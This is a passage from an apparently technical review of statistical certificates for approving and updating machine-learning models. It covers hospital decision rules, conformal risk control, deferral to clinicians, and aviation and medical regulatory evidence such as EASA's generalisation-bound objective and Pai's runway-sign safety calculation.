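Late labels can also be wrong. Singh points out that doctors often cannot tell whether a patient has sepsis while it is developing. Wong and colleagues identified cases partly from orders for antibiotics and cultures, and they acknowledge that an alert might have prompted those orders and made the model look more accurate. Sepsis rates did not change after the new version was introduced, which is some evidence against this but doesn't rule it out. A model can also look less accurate than it is, because if a correct warning leads to treatment that prevents the predicted outcome, the records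 will show a false alarm.

Hospitals can reduce this problem by running a model silently before clinicians see its scores. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions that way, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care. Once a model is in use, experts can review a random sample of patients without seeing its scores. The sample has to include patients who triggered no alert, because reviewing only those who did would not reveal missed cases.

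## From a bound to a decision

A hospital whose certificate is valid for its own patients still has to decide whether to use the model. The certificate helps only if it bounds the quantity the decision depends on, and an excess-risk certificate often doesn't.

### Excess risk and a limit on total risk

Suppose a hospital will accept a model that is wrong on at most 5% of patients, and a certificate bounds the model's excess risk at 1 percentage point. If the best possible predictor is wrong on 12% of patients, the model is wrong on between 12% and 13%. It exceeds the hospital's limit, although better training could lower its error rate by at most 1 percentage point.

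The certificate does help the hospital decide whether to pay for more training. If the model gets 130 of 1,000 test cases wrong, the lower 95% limit on its total risk is 11.3%. The certificate shows that at most 1 point of this is excess risk, so the irreducible risk is at least 10.3%, and no model that uses the same inputs can meet the 5% limit. (Each bound can fail with probability 5%, so the conclusion holds with at least 90% confidence.) The hospital should look for more informative inputs or drop the project. A test of total risk alone can't show that more training would be insufficient, because a high total risk can come from either poor training or an unpredictable outcome.

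To approve a model from an excess-risk certificate, the hospital also needs an upper limit on the irreducible risk. This limit can come from any earlier model for the same task, since no model can have a lower risk than the best possible predictor. If an older model got 3% of 10,000 test cases wrong, the irreducible risk is at most 3.3%. A new model with an excess risk of at most 1 point then has a total risk of at most 4.3%, which passes. But if those 10,000 cases are still available and the new model didn't train on them, the hospital could test the new model on them directly and get a total-risk limit without the extra point. Combining the two limits is therefore useful mainly when the hospital has the old result but no longer has the test cases.

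Under squared loss, the irreducible risk is the noise variance, and half the mean squared difference between two repeated measurements estimates it if they are independent given the inputs. Two blood-pressure readings from the same patient are not, because both depend on factors missing from the record, such as diet. The readings therefore differ too little, and the estimate of the irreducible risk is too low, which is the unsafe direction.

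### Comparison with current practice

Most hospitals are choosing between a model and what they already do. If both use the same inputs, the irreducible risk cancels:

R(new) − R(old) = excess risk of new − excess risk of old

The last term can't be negative. A certificate of 1 point therefore shows that the new model is at most 1 point worse than any alternative that uses the same inputs, such as an older model, a scoring chart or a clinician reading the record. It doesn't cover a doctor who examines the patient, because the doctor has information that the "best possible" predictor lacks. It also can't show that the model is better than current practice.

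To compare two models directly, an auditor needs labels only for the cases on which they disagree. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) points out that a case on which they agree adds nothing to the difference between their risks, whatever the right answer is. Suppose the old and new models give different yes-or-no answers on 400 of 10,000 patients. The auditor labels only those 400 and finds that the new model is right on 230. The new model therefore makes 60 fewer errors, an improvement of 0.6 percentage points with a lower 95% limit of about 0.27. This method works only for losses that depend on the prediction itself, which excludes measures of how well a model's probability scores are calibrated.

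### Choosing an action at a threshold

Excess risk is the right quantity when a hospital must act one way or the other on the information it has. Suppose a nurse phones a discharged patient if the model's estimated probability of readmission, f(x), is above a threshold c. Scale the costs so that an unnecessary call costs c and a missed readmission costs 1 − c. If the true probability is f⋆(x), calling costs c(1 − f⋆) on average and not calling costs (1 − c)f⋆. The difference is

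c(1 − f⋆) − (1 − c)f⋆ = c − f⋆

The best policy is therefore to call when f⋆ is above c, and a wrong choice costs |f⋆ − c| more than the right one. The model leads to a wrong choice only if c lies between f and f⋆, in which case f⋆ is at least as far from f as it is from c. Averaging over patients gives

extra cost ≤ E|f⋆(X) − f(X)| ≤ √( E[(f⋆(X) − f(X))²] )

The second step holds because a mean is never larger than the corresponding root mean square. The quantity under the root is the excess squared risk, so a bound of 0.0025 on it limits the extra cost to 0.05 per patient. The nurse's policy may still cost a lot if readmission is hard to predict, but no other policy based on the same records, including calling nobody, can cost more than 0.05 less per patient.

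The average runs over future patients, so the excess-risk bound has to be a random-design one, like the 2026 bound of Hu and Simchi-Levi.

Suppose an unnecessary call costs $100 and a missed readmission $900. Then c is 0.1 and one unit of cost is $1,000. If 20% of patients return, calling everyone costs 0.1 × 80% = 0.08, or $80 per patient, and needs no model. The certificate is useful only if it limits the extra cost to less than 0.08, which requires an excess squared risk below 0.0064. Refitting bounds are far larger than this. In the sine-wave experiment, the subsampling term alone added 2.0.

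The square-root bound is exact in the worst case. If every patient's true probability were c + 0.05 and the model always predicted c, the nurse would call nobody and the extra cost would be 0.05. Usually, though, many patients are far from the threshold, and only a large error changes the decision for them. If only 4% of predictions were within 10 percentage points of the threshold, the same excess risk of 0.0025 would limit the extra cost to about 0.01. A hospital can count those predictions without labels.

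When c = 0.5, each kind of error costs 0.5, so the limit on the excess error rate is twice the limit on the extra cost. An excess squared risk of 0.0025 then means an error rate at most 10 percentage points above the best possible. Squared-loss certificates can therefore limit the excess error rate indirectly, but the limit is weak.

### The cost of a failed certificate

These calculations treat the bound as true, but it fails with probability up to δ. If losses lie between 0 and L, the risk is at most B when the certificate holds and at most L when it fails. Averaging over repeated certifications gives

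E[R] ≤ E[B] + δL

With δ = 5% and L = 1, a certificate of 1% can leave an average risk of 6%, most of it from the times when the certificate fails. Lowering δ to 0.1% reduces the average to 1.1%. If the model makes no errors in testing, this takes about 2.3 times as many test cases. If the worst loss is 100 times larger, even δ = 0.1% can add 0.1 to the average risk, so the choice of δ should depend on the size of the worst loss.

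The 6% assumes that a model with a failed certificate is wrong every time, which held-out tests rule out. Certifying a 1% error rate at δ = 5% takes 299 cases without an error, and a model with error rate p passes with probability (1 − p)²⁹⁹. If a rejected model causes no loss, the average loss is p(1 − p)²⁹⁹, which is never more than about 0.12% because a very bad model almost never passes. Knowing only that a certificate is wrong with probability at most δ isn't enough to establish this smaller bound. The 6% and 0.12% figures are for averages over all submitted models, and the average among approved models can be much higher if most submissions are bad.

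### Approving a model under attack

The approval rule can also cover adversarial attacks, which make small, deliberate changes to an input, such as an image, to cause a wrong answer. *PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that limits the chance of declaring a model safe when its risk under attack is above a chosen level.

An attacker can choose settings, such as how many steps the attack takes, and the model must be safe for all of them. Feng and colleagues compute a p-value for each setting and declare the model safe only if every p-value is at most 5%. They don't need to divide the 5% among the settings. If the model is unsafe, its risk is above the limit for at least one setting, and they would wrongly declare it safe only if that setting's p-value were at most 5%, which happens at most 5% of the time.

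The test was applied to nine image classifiers with a risk limit of 10% and 1,000 ImageNet images. By the test's formula, a model passes if the worst setting succeeds on about 80 images or fewer. Larger models did better than smaller ones, and vision transformers did better than ResNets. Trying every setting is slow, so a search algorithm estimates the largest p-value. The theorem allows for search error by lowering the 5% threshold, but the correction contains unspecified constants, so a user can't calculate it exactly.

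A model that passes may still be inaccurate. Feng and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model was right before it and wrong after it. A model that is wrong on every image therefore has zero risk under attack and would pass. To limit total errors, a hospital would have to add the model's ordinary error rate to its risk under attack and set a limit on the sum. The guarantee also covers only one type of attack and one limit on how much the attack can change an image.

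Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't limit how often safe models fail. A model with a true risk under attack of 9%, which is within the limit, would pass only about 15% of the time when tested on 1,000 images. They argue that too much caution is not necessarily bad in a first step towards safety certification. That is reasonable if rejecting the model does little harm, but not if the hospital then keeps using something worse.

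### Accepting an update

An update rule compares a new model with the current one and accepts the new model only if the upper confidence limit on the change in risk, R(new) − R(old), is zero or less. As with the approval rule, the chance of accepting a worse model is at most δ. In the example with 400 disagreements, the upper limit on the change is −0.27 points, so the rule accepts the new model. The rule does not test whether either model is good, so a model that is wrong on 14% of patients can replace one that is wrong on 15%.

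Releasing every update that testing hasn't shown to be harmful is risky. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) compares this rule with one that releases an update only if testing shows that any harm is within the tolerance. When the new model's true score is 0.20 lower, the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10, the first rule releases the worse model 56% of the time and the second releases it 0.08% of the time. Less testing makes the first rule even riskier, and doubling the standard error would raise its release rate to about 81%.

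The risk of accepting at least one worse model also grows with the number of updates, and becomes large over many updates if each has a 5% chance of error. *SGM* (2025), a framework for AI systems that modify themselves, therefore divides a total error probability δ among all the attempted updates. With probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted change is then a real improvement, provided the score and the population stay the same. For example, a developer with δ = 5% could allow a 2.5% chance of error on the first attempt, 1.25% on the second, and keep halving it. By the tenth attempt the allowance is about 0.005%, and confirming an improvement of the same size takes about four times as many cases as on the first.

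Rejected attempts also have to count against δ. In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026), each attempt uses its share of δ whether or not it passes, so the guarantee holds even if the updates come from an adversary or from a language model that reads every deployment decision. Tolerances accumulate too. If each update may be half a point worse than the last, ten updates may lose five points, so it is safer to compare each new version with the original as well.

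A hospital may care more about the share of accepted updates that were not improvements, which δ does not limit. *BRIDGE* (2026) bounds this share for clinical models by checking accepted updates against a reference that played no part in the decisions. The sample size for this bound is the number of accepted updates, so even if the reference confirmed every one, it would take 59 accepted updates to show with 95% confidence that at most 5% were not improvements.

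### Deferring to a person

A hospital can also let a model decide only the cases on which it is confident, and send the rest to a clinician. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2022, is one way to set the threshold. The hospital takes n labelled cases and counts, for each possible threshold, the cases on which the model would have acted and been wrong. It picks the lowest confidence threshold for which

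(errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 1,000 cases and α = 2%, this allows 19 errors. The probability that the model will act wrongly on the next patient is guaranteed to be at most 2%.

The proof starts with the case where the next patient's outcome is already known. The hospital could then choose the lowest threshold that gives at most α(n + 1) errors among all n + 1 cases. Its actual rule is at least as strict, because it counts the next patient as an error in advance (the "+ 1"). If all n + 1 cases come from the same population, each is equally likely to be the next patient, so the chance that the next patient is one of the errors is at most α.

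This guarantee is weaker than it may seem because the 2% is an average over possible sets of calibration cases. If the model's errors are common enough for the limit to matter, nearly half of those sets will lead to a threshold whose true risk is above 2%. A test at 95% confidence would allow only 12 errors at a threshold fixed in advance. The 2% also refers to all patients, including those the model doesn't handle. If it handles only 10% of patients, it could be wrong on 20% of those and still meet the limit.

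*Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) addresses both problems for a compressed language model that passes difficult cases to the uncompressed version. It puts an upper confidence limit on the risk among the cases that the compressed model handles itself. If no threshold for passing on cases meets the limit, every case goes to the uncompressed model. But "risk" here means disagreement with the uncompressed model, so errors that both versions make don't count.

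A system that always defers makes no errors of its own and is useless, so a risk limit has to come with a minimum share of cases handled, as *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) notes. That share can be small when the guarantee is strict. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) compares an invalid but common shortcut with a valid 90%-confidence method, for software that extracts data from documents:

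| Risk limit | Handled automatically, shortcut | Handled automatically, valid method |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 10% | 10.7% | 3.0% |
| 15% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| 20% | 34.8% | 29.4% |

At the 5% limit, the shortcut's average risk was above 5%, so some of the automation it appeared to allow was unsafe. The valid method allowed no automation because about 200 calibration documents were too few to support the certificate.

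More calibration data can't make up for a model that is not accurate enough. If a model is wrong on 40% of cases, it has to defer at least 30% of all cases to keep errors to no more than 10% of the total, even if its wrong answers could be identified perfectly. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) finds that the tasks most in need of a guarantee are the hardest to certify. When thresholds set on one dataset were used on others, where average losses were at least 0.40, the risk exceeded its target in 14 of 16 tests. A method that kept adjusting the threshold brought the long-run risk back towards the target only by abstaining more often.

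The total error rate includes the clinicians' errors too. Suppose a model handles 80% of patients and is wrong on 1% of them, while clinicians are wrong on 15% of the other 20%, which are the difficult cases. The total error rate is 0.8% + 3% = 3.8%. A certificate for the model's share alone would not cover most of these errors, so a hospital needs to test the model and clinicians together, with the clinicians working as they would in practice.

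### Acting on a set of possible diagnoses

Deferral is one of several cautious actions a clinician might take. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) studies how to choose among these actions using prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers that include the true one with probability at least 1 − α. The paper's rule picks the action whose worst outcome, across the answers in the set, is best.

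They tested it on chest X-rays, with utilities from 0 to 10 that they constructed with AI assistance. Suppose the set for one patient contains "normal" and "COVID-19". The first two rows below are their utilities, and the last two follow by arithmetic:

| | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Additional testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Worst case | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
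| Average, if COVID-19 has a 10% chance | 9.0 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4.4 |

For this patient, the max-min rule selects more tests, with a certified utility of at least 4. Someone who maximises average utility would take no action.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that the max-min rule is optimal for a risk-averse user who wants the highest utility that can be guaranteed with probability 1 − α across patients. With the right prediction sets, such a user does as well seeing only the set as seeing the full probabilities. The method builds these sets by varying coverage between patients, giving more where it raises the guaranteed utility most. It uses labelled calibration cases to choose a single number that controls how coverage is divided and keeps the overall coverage at 1 − α.

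In the X-ray test, a policy that maximised average utility took no action for over 60% of patients with COVID-19. The risk-averse method, with α = 2%, reduced this share to under 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%.

Much of the difference may come from the utilities, which would weaken the case for risk aversion. With the values in the table, testing has a higher average utility than taking no action only when the chance of COVID-19 exceeds 43%. If missing a case is a critical mistake, as Kiyani and colleagues call it, a utility of 0 seems too mild when testing a healthy patient gets 4. With a utility of −100 for a missed case, someone who maximises average utility would order tests once the chance exceeded about 5%. The max-min rule is most useful when nobody trusts the probabilities or can agree on how bad the worst outcomes are.

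The guarantee ignores how bad the remaining α of outcomes are. A 2% chance of a death and a 2% chance of a wasted prescription count the same if both fall outside the guarantee. The guarantee also holds only on average over patients. Kiyani and colleagues leave guarantees for each diagnosis or action to future work, although they say their main results extend to groups named in advance.

They also assume that the action doesn't change the outcome being predicted. This is reasonable for a diagnosis, but a phone call to a patient may prevent a predicted readmission. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the utility certificate to such cases by considering the outcome that would follow the chosen action. Hospital records show only what happened after the action someone took, so the extension needs stronger data or assumptions than a diagnosis does.

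### The cost of waiting

All these rules reduce the chance of adopting a bad model by delaying or rejecting some good ones. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm the current method does in the meantime.

Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients a week and its current method is wrong on 6% of them. The staff think there is an 80% chance that a new model is wrong on only 4% and a 20% chance that it is wrong on 10%. Using the model at once would prevent 20 errors a week if it is good and add 40 if it is bad, so on average it would prevent 8 a week, or 416 over a year. If a ten-week test could show for certain whether the model is good, waiting for the result and using the model only if it is good would prevent an average of 16 errors a week for the remaining 42 weeks, or 672. Waiting is better unless the test takes more than 26 weeks.

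The hospital could also start using the model while testing it, and withdraw it if it proves bad. This prevents 752 errors on average, more than either of the other plans. But it depends on the staff being right to be optimistic. If the chance of a good model were below two-thirds, the model would add errors on average during the test. The hospital must also be able to withdraw the model, which may be difficult once clinicians rely on it.

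*Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (2026) studies a similar trade-off for a series of updates whose release dates a developer must fix in advance. The developer loses some of a new version's value by releasing it late, but risks replacing a better version by releasing it early. Over a long enough period, the developer can release more and more updates while the average value lost to delay falls towards zero. This long-run result is more reassuring for a company that will update a model for years than for a hospital that will replace a model once.

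Some caution is also unnecessary. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) uses the part of the risk allowance that standard conformal risk control leaves unused. Its threshold is never more cautious than the standard one, and the guarantee is the same.

If the current method is poor, comparing the new model with it is better than applying a fixed limit, which can reject a model that makes far fewer errors than the current method. But the comparison should also cover the most serious errors separately, because a model that makes fewer errors overall could still miss more of the patients who would die without treatment.

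## What aviation and medical regulators ask for

Unlike a hospital, which can set its own rule for accepting a model, an aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator. In its guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explicitly asks for generalisation bounds, which are upper limits on how much worse a model does on new cases than on its training data.

### EASA's objective LM-04

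In March 2024, EASA published Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive guidance. The full text of Objective LM-04 is "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds."

The suggested means of compliance defines the gap as the difference between the model's error in operation and its error on the training data. A bound then has the form

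Pr( gap < ε ) > 1 − δ

LM-04 therefore concerns neither excess risk nor total risk, and even a model that ignores its inputs could easily meet it. Under a separate objective, LM-09, the applicant measures the trained model's performance on a test set and uses the result in the safety assessment.

As an example of a bound, EASA gives a formula based on the VC dimension d, with n training cases:

gap < √( (d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

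For a network with a VC dimension of one million, this formula requires about 3.5 billion training cases to limit the gap to 5 percentage points. EASA accepts that bounds for neural networks are often too large without "an unreasonable amount of training data", though it doesn't rule out sharper ones in the future. For now, applicants can use bounds from the testing phase, which don't depend on the model's complexity but require a large additional test set. In practice, most developers of deep networks therefore use held-out testing to meet EASA's request for a generalisation bound.

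Under another objective, LM-14, the applicant verifies the bound using the test set. This check is informative if the bound was computed from the training data. A bound computed from the test set would always pass, because the error rate on a set of cases is always below the upper limit computed from those same cases. The applicant would need a second test set to check such a bound.

Several other provisions help ensure that the test result applies to the model in the aircraft. The test set must share no cases with the training data, and a developer who resumes training after a poor test result may need a new test set. The applicant must repeat the test after converting the model to run on the aircraft's hardware. EASA does not currently accept systems that keep learning in service, and a certificate for a fixed model would not cover them.

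### Attempts to compute usable bounds

EASA bases its view of neural-network bounds on a 2020 study it carried out with Daedalean, a Swiss developer of flight-control software. The study used a camera-based landing guidance system. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe a second joint study, on a network that spots other aircraft. The first study had dealt with performance guarantees mostly in the abstract, while this one examined how to preserve them when a model moves from the development computer to the aircraft. Cima and colleagues also warn that evaluating several models on the test set may invalidate the guarantees unless developers control it carefully.

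EASA then commissioned a two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. One of its aims was to find practical ways of meeting LM-04. The project's slides, which EASA (2024) presented at a conference that July, give targets and results for three aviation tasks:

| Task | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
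| Transcribing air traffic control speech | At most 10% of words wrong | Excellent on Airbus's own recordings, poor on others |
| Finding damage in photographs of aircraft | 95% accuracy | 41% for lightning strikes, 62% for dents |
| Reproducing the collision-avoidance tables of ACAS Xu, a system for drones | 100% accuracy | Good, but below 100% |

The project tried several generalisation bounds, first on simple tasks and then on these three. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues conclude in *MLEAP*, the project's final report, that the bounds can be precise for moderately sized networks. The bounds computed for deep networks were inconclusive. According to the slides, bounds computed before training were vacuous for networks with very many weights. Bounds computed after training were tighter but still too high for deep networks, and only small networks with a lot of data got tight bounds.

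Of the three tasks, collision avoidance best fits that last description. It uses 45 fairly small networks, and the tables provide about 600 million inputs with known answers. But a developer could run the networks on every entry and count the errors, so a statistical bound on the error rate for those entries would be unnecessary.

In the speech task, the Airbus model was trained on recordings from a few French airports, and the project team suspected that this was one reason for its poor results elsewhere. A tight bound computed from those recordings could have been correct and still been of little use to an airport in another country.

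The team also tested the stability of training, the subject of objective LM-11, by removing part of the data. Stability matters because sufficiently stable algorithms have tight bounds, as Gastpar and colleagues proved. For one type of dent, accuracy held up until the team had removed 75% of the training data. For another, accuracy was stable until they had removed 55%, but at around 10%, which would be useless in an inspection.

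### From guidance to rules

The Concept Paper is guidance, but EASA has begun to turn its approach into regulation. In November 2025, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA presents the proposal as a response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. EASA expects the proposed rules to maintain aviation's current level of safety.

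The proposal sets out a general framework rather than rules for particular aircraft systems. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposal's requirements, which cover areas such as transparency and human oversight, as independent of technology. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the consultation was to last three months, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to the rules for each area of aviation. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) outlined NPA 2025-07 and a proposed third issue of the Concept Paper. The guidance on bounds may therefore change again before it becomes binding.

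Article 9 of the AI Act requires a risk management system, and Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) points out that neither article specifies what kind of evidence a developer must provide, and that no major framework for regulating AI states in numbers how much risk is acceptable. A developer could submit a certificate as part of the technical documentation, but the Act sets no limit to compare it with.

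### From an error rate to a hazard rate

Aviation has numerical limits, but they apply to dangerous events rather than to a network's errors. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose using a generalisation bound to connect the two. Engineers already set a tolerable hazard rate for many systems, such as one dangerous failure in a million hours. In the simplest case, if a certificate limits the network's error rate to B, then

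hazard rate ≤ uses per hour × B × chance that an error causes the hazard

and the developer has to show that the right-hand side is below the tolerable rate. If it isn't, Kaindl and Kramer would have the developer add training data, especially unusual cases, and try again.

This would be more ambitious than normal practice for software. Under the car-safety standard ISO 26262, for example, developers follow a rigorous process but do not estimate the probability that the software will fail. However, the proposal is a vision paper without a worked example, and its loop has two statistical problems. Adding hand-picked unusual cases makes the training data unrepresentative of normal use, as Kaindl and Kramer acknowledge, and the failure probability has to cover every round of the loop.

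Relating probabilities measured on a dataset to those in the real environment was still an open problem a year later. The DEEL Certification Workgroup's *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists it among its main challenges.

### A worked example with a runway sign

Pai (2025) does such a calculation in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A deep network looks for the sign in each of 12 camera images, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6.

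The calculation starts with how much harm a failure could do. A faulty warning counts as a minor failure because pilots also watch for signs. Aviation guidance allows such a failure at most once in 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree, which shows how failures of individual parts combine into a failure of the system, divides this allowance among the parts. Under this division, the network and its vote may miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations.

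The next step is to find the error rate per image that meets this limit. The system fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more of the 12 images. If the chance of a miss is p for each image and the images are independent, the probability of failure is

Σ (12 choose i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

This equals 2 in 10,000 when p is about 12.4%, so the network's risk on images that contain a sign must be no higher than that. To leave a margin, Pai requires a miss rate of at most 10% in testing, for which the formula gives a failure rate of 0.5 in 10,000.

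The last step is to calculate how many test images are needed. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality with a failure probability of 0.1% and a tolerance of 1.2 percentage points, half the distance between 10% and 12.4%. This gives 26,393 independent images. With the whole distance and the exact binomial limit, about 1,800 images would be enough if 10% of them were missed.

In this calculation, redundancy allows a network that misses one sign in eight images to be part of a system that misses one sign in 5,000. A limit of 12.4% is also loose enough for some certificates from training data to be useful, since Göring and colleagues' bound for a CIFAR-10 classifier was exactly 12.4%. By the same formula, a network with a miss rate of about 2% per image would give a system that fails once in a billion operations.

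All of this assumes that the network's errors on different images are independent, and Pai acknowledges that they are not. Successive frames from one camera show the same sign in the same light. Suppose one sign in 100 is so faded that the network misses it in every image, and the network misses the other signs in 9.1% of images. The average miss rate is 10%, so the network meets the requirement for single images. But the system misses at least one sign in 100, which is 50 times the permitted rate.

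Pai argues that developers can assume independence when setting the requirements as long as they verify them with realistic, dependent images. This works if they verify the requirement for the whole system, which means testing approaches to a sign rather than single images. Checking only the average miss rate per image would not reveal the problem with faded signs, however many images they used. Showing with 95% confidence that the system misses at most 2 signs in 10,000 would take about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure. At 12 images each, that is 180,000 images, compared with 26,393 in the original calculation.

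The example is also simpler than a real system. Pai assumes that the camera works properly and that nothing else in the scene looks like the sign. Pai leaves false detections for later work and says that the current requirements are too optimistic because they omit them.

Pai sets the certificate's failure probability at 0.1%, five times the permitted failure rate of 2 in 10,000. A developer who relied on anything other than a held-out test would have to show separately that the network could not be very bad when the certificate fails.

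### A limit set in advance by an authority

Levy and Perl propose a two-stage procedure to supply the numerical limit that AI law lacks. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of disturbances, such as glare or sensor noise, that the system must tolerate. The developer then uses statistical tools to show that the system's failure rate stays below that limit.

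The first stage is the stronger part of the proposal. How much risk to accept is a value judgement, and Levy and Perl want the authority to make it publicly before anyone tests the system. Setting the limit first also prevents a developer from choosing it after seeing the result. This stage doesn't depend on a particular tool, so an authority could combine it with an ordinary held-out test.

For the second stage, Levy and Perl recommend two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA estimates how often random disturbances of a single input cause an error:

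1. Create many randomly disturbed copies of the input.
2. Run the network on each copy and record its highest confidence in any wrong answer.
3. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution, and transform them if they do not.
4. Use the normal curve to calculate how often the score would cross the threshold for an error.

gRoMA repeats this for many inputs of one kind, such as images of pedestrians, and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to allow for the limited number of inputs.

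RoMA relies on the normal curve to estimate the rate of errors that never occurred in the sample, and this reliance is also its main weakness. Levy and Perl's example uses a limit of one failure in a billion, which corresponds to a score about six standard deviations above the mean. The highest score in a sample of 1,000 copies is usually only a little more than three above. A test for normality can detect an unusual shape within the range of the data, but it can't confirm the shape beyond that range. If one disturbance in a million caused an error for some unrelated reason, 99.9% of such samples would contain no such error. Levy and Perl acknowledge that a narrow but catastrophic weakness could lead to the certification of an unsafe system.

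The paper's evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from error rates far above a limit of one in a billion. On collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of those from an exact method and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. For a language model reading text with typing errors, it estimated robustness at 94.44% and 93.94% in two cases where the true values were 94.61% and 93.84%. Both estimates are good, but the second overstates robustness, which is the unsafe direction, and an error of 0.1 percentage points is a million times larger than the one-in-a-billion limit.

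The scores in the language-model test often failed the check for normality, so the method could not give a formal guarantee there. Levy and Perl suggest either testing every possible disturbance, which quickly becomes impractical, or redefining the disturbances until the scores look normal. Redefining them undermines the first stage, in which the authority was supposed to fix the disturbances in advance, and the certificate may then cover only the conditions that suit the tool.

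Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an emergency braking system for cars but report no measurements from one. Such a system probably could not pass. To certify a failure rate of at most one in a billion, the margin from Hoeffding's inequality alone has to be below one in a billion, which requires 2.3 billion billion images at 99% confidence. A computer that processed a million images a second would need about 73,000 years, even without the disturbed copies of each image. An exact test would need 4.6 billion images without a failure, which is far fewer but still a huge number to collect and label.

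The example also compares different units. The limit is one failure in a billion operating hours, but the tools estimate the chance of an error per disturbed image. At ten images a second, the system processes 36,000 images an hour, and the developer would need a calculation like Pai's to connect the two rates. gRoMA also examines only images that the network classifies correctly before any disturbance, so a network that missed 10% of pedestrians in perfect conditions could still get an excellent score.

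### Evidence for a medical device

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR without an excess-risk certificate. The system examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. It was the first authorised device to make such a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image.

The main evidence was a clinical trial that Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues published that year. They tested the finished system on 900 patients with diabetes at ten primary-care sites. It detected 87.2% of the patients who had more than mild diabetic retinopathy, with a 95% confidence interval of 81.8% to 91.2%. In certificate terms, the upper limit on its miss rate was therefore about 18%.

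This is a held-out test, and it covers more than a certificate for the network alone would. The clinics' own staff took the photographs, so the result includes the effects of the camera and the people using it. The result also separates missed disease from false alarms, which a single error rate would combine. The interval is wide because only about 200 of the patients had the disease at the relevant stage. An excess-risk certificate could not have replaced the trial, because it would not have shown how many cases of the disease the system would miss.

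### The place of a bound in a safety case

In aviation, a bound on a network's error rate would support one entry in a fault tree. In Pai's example, that entry is the chance that the network and its vote fail to confirm a sign during a taxi operation, and it determines the limit on the miss rate per image. The developer still needs evidence that errors in different images do not coincide too often, that the aircraft's hardware runs the model correctly, and that the system operates under the conditions the developer tested.

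Cima and colleagues treat the last of these as essential. They plan to combine performance guarantees with runtime monitoring, which checks whether each input resembles the data used in development. The monitor's errors then have to fit within the same safety limit. Suppose that one taxi operation in 1,000 takes place in conditions the test data did not cover, that the network always misses the sign in those conditions, and that the monitor detects 90% of these cases. The undetected cases would cause one missed sign in 10,000 operations, which is half of Pai's entire allowance. A tighter bound on the network's error rate in conditions the test data did cover would not reduce this figure.

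Galibert and colleagues similarly recommend supplementing generalisation bounds with statistical tests, simulations of different scenarios and an analysis of the model's errors. The error analysis matters because an accuracy of 95% can be acceptable or dangerous depending on what happens in the other 5% of cases. EASA's objectives also require separate checks of how a model responds to small changes in its inputs and to adverse conditions such as snow and fog.

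A bound on excess risk does not fit naturally into such a fault tree, because a missed sign endangers the aircraft whether or not a better network could have found it. As in the hospital's case, if the network's error rate is too high, the bound could still help the developer choose between more training and better inputs, such as a second sensor.
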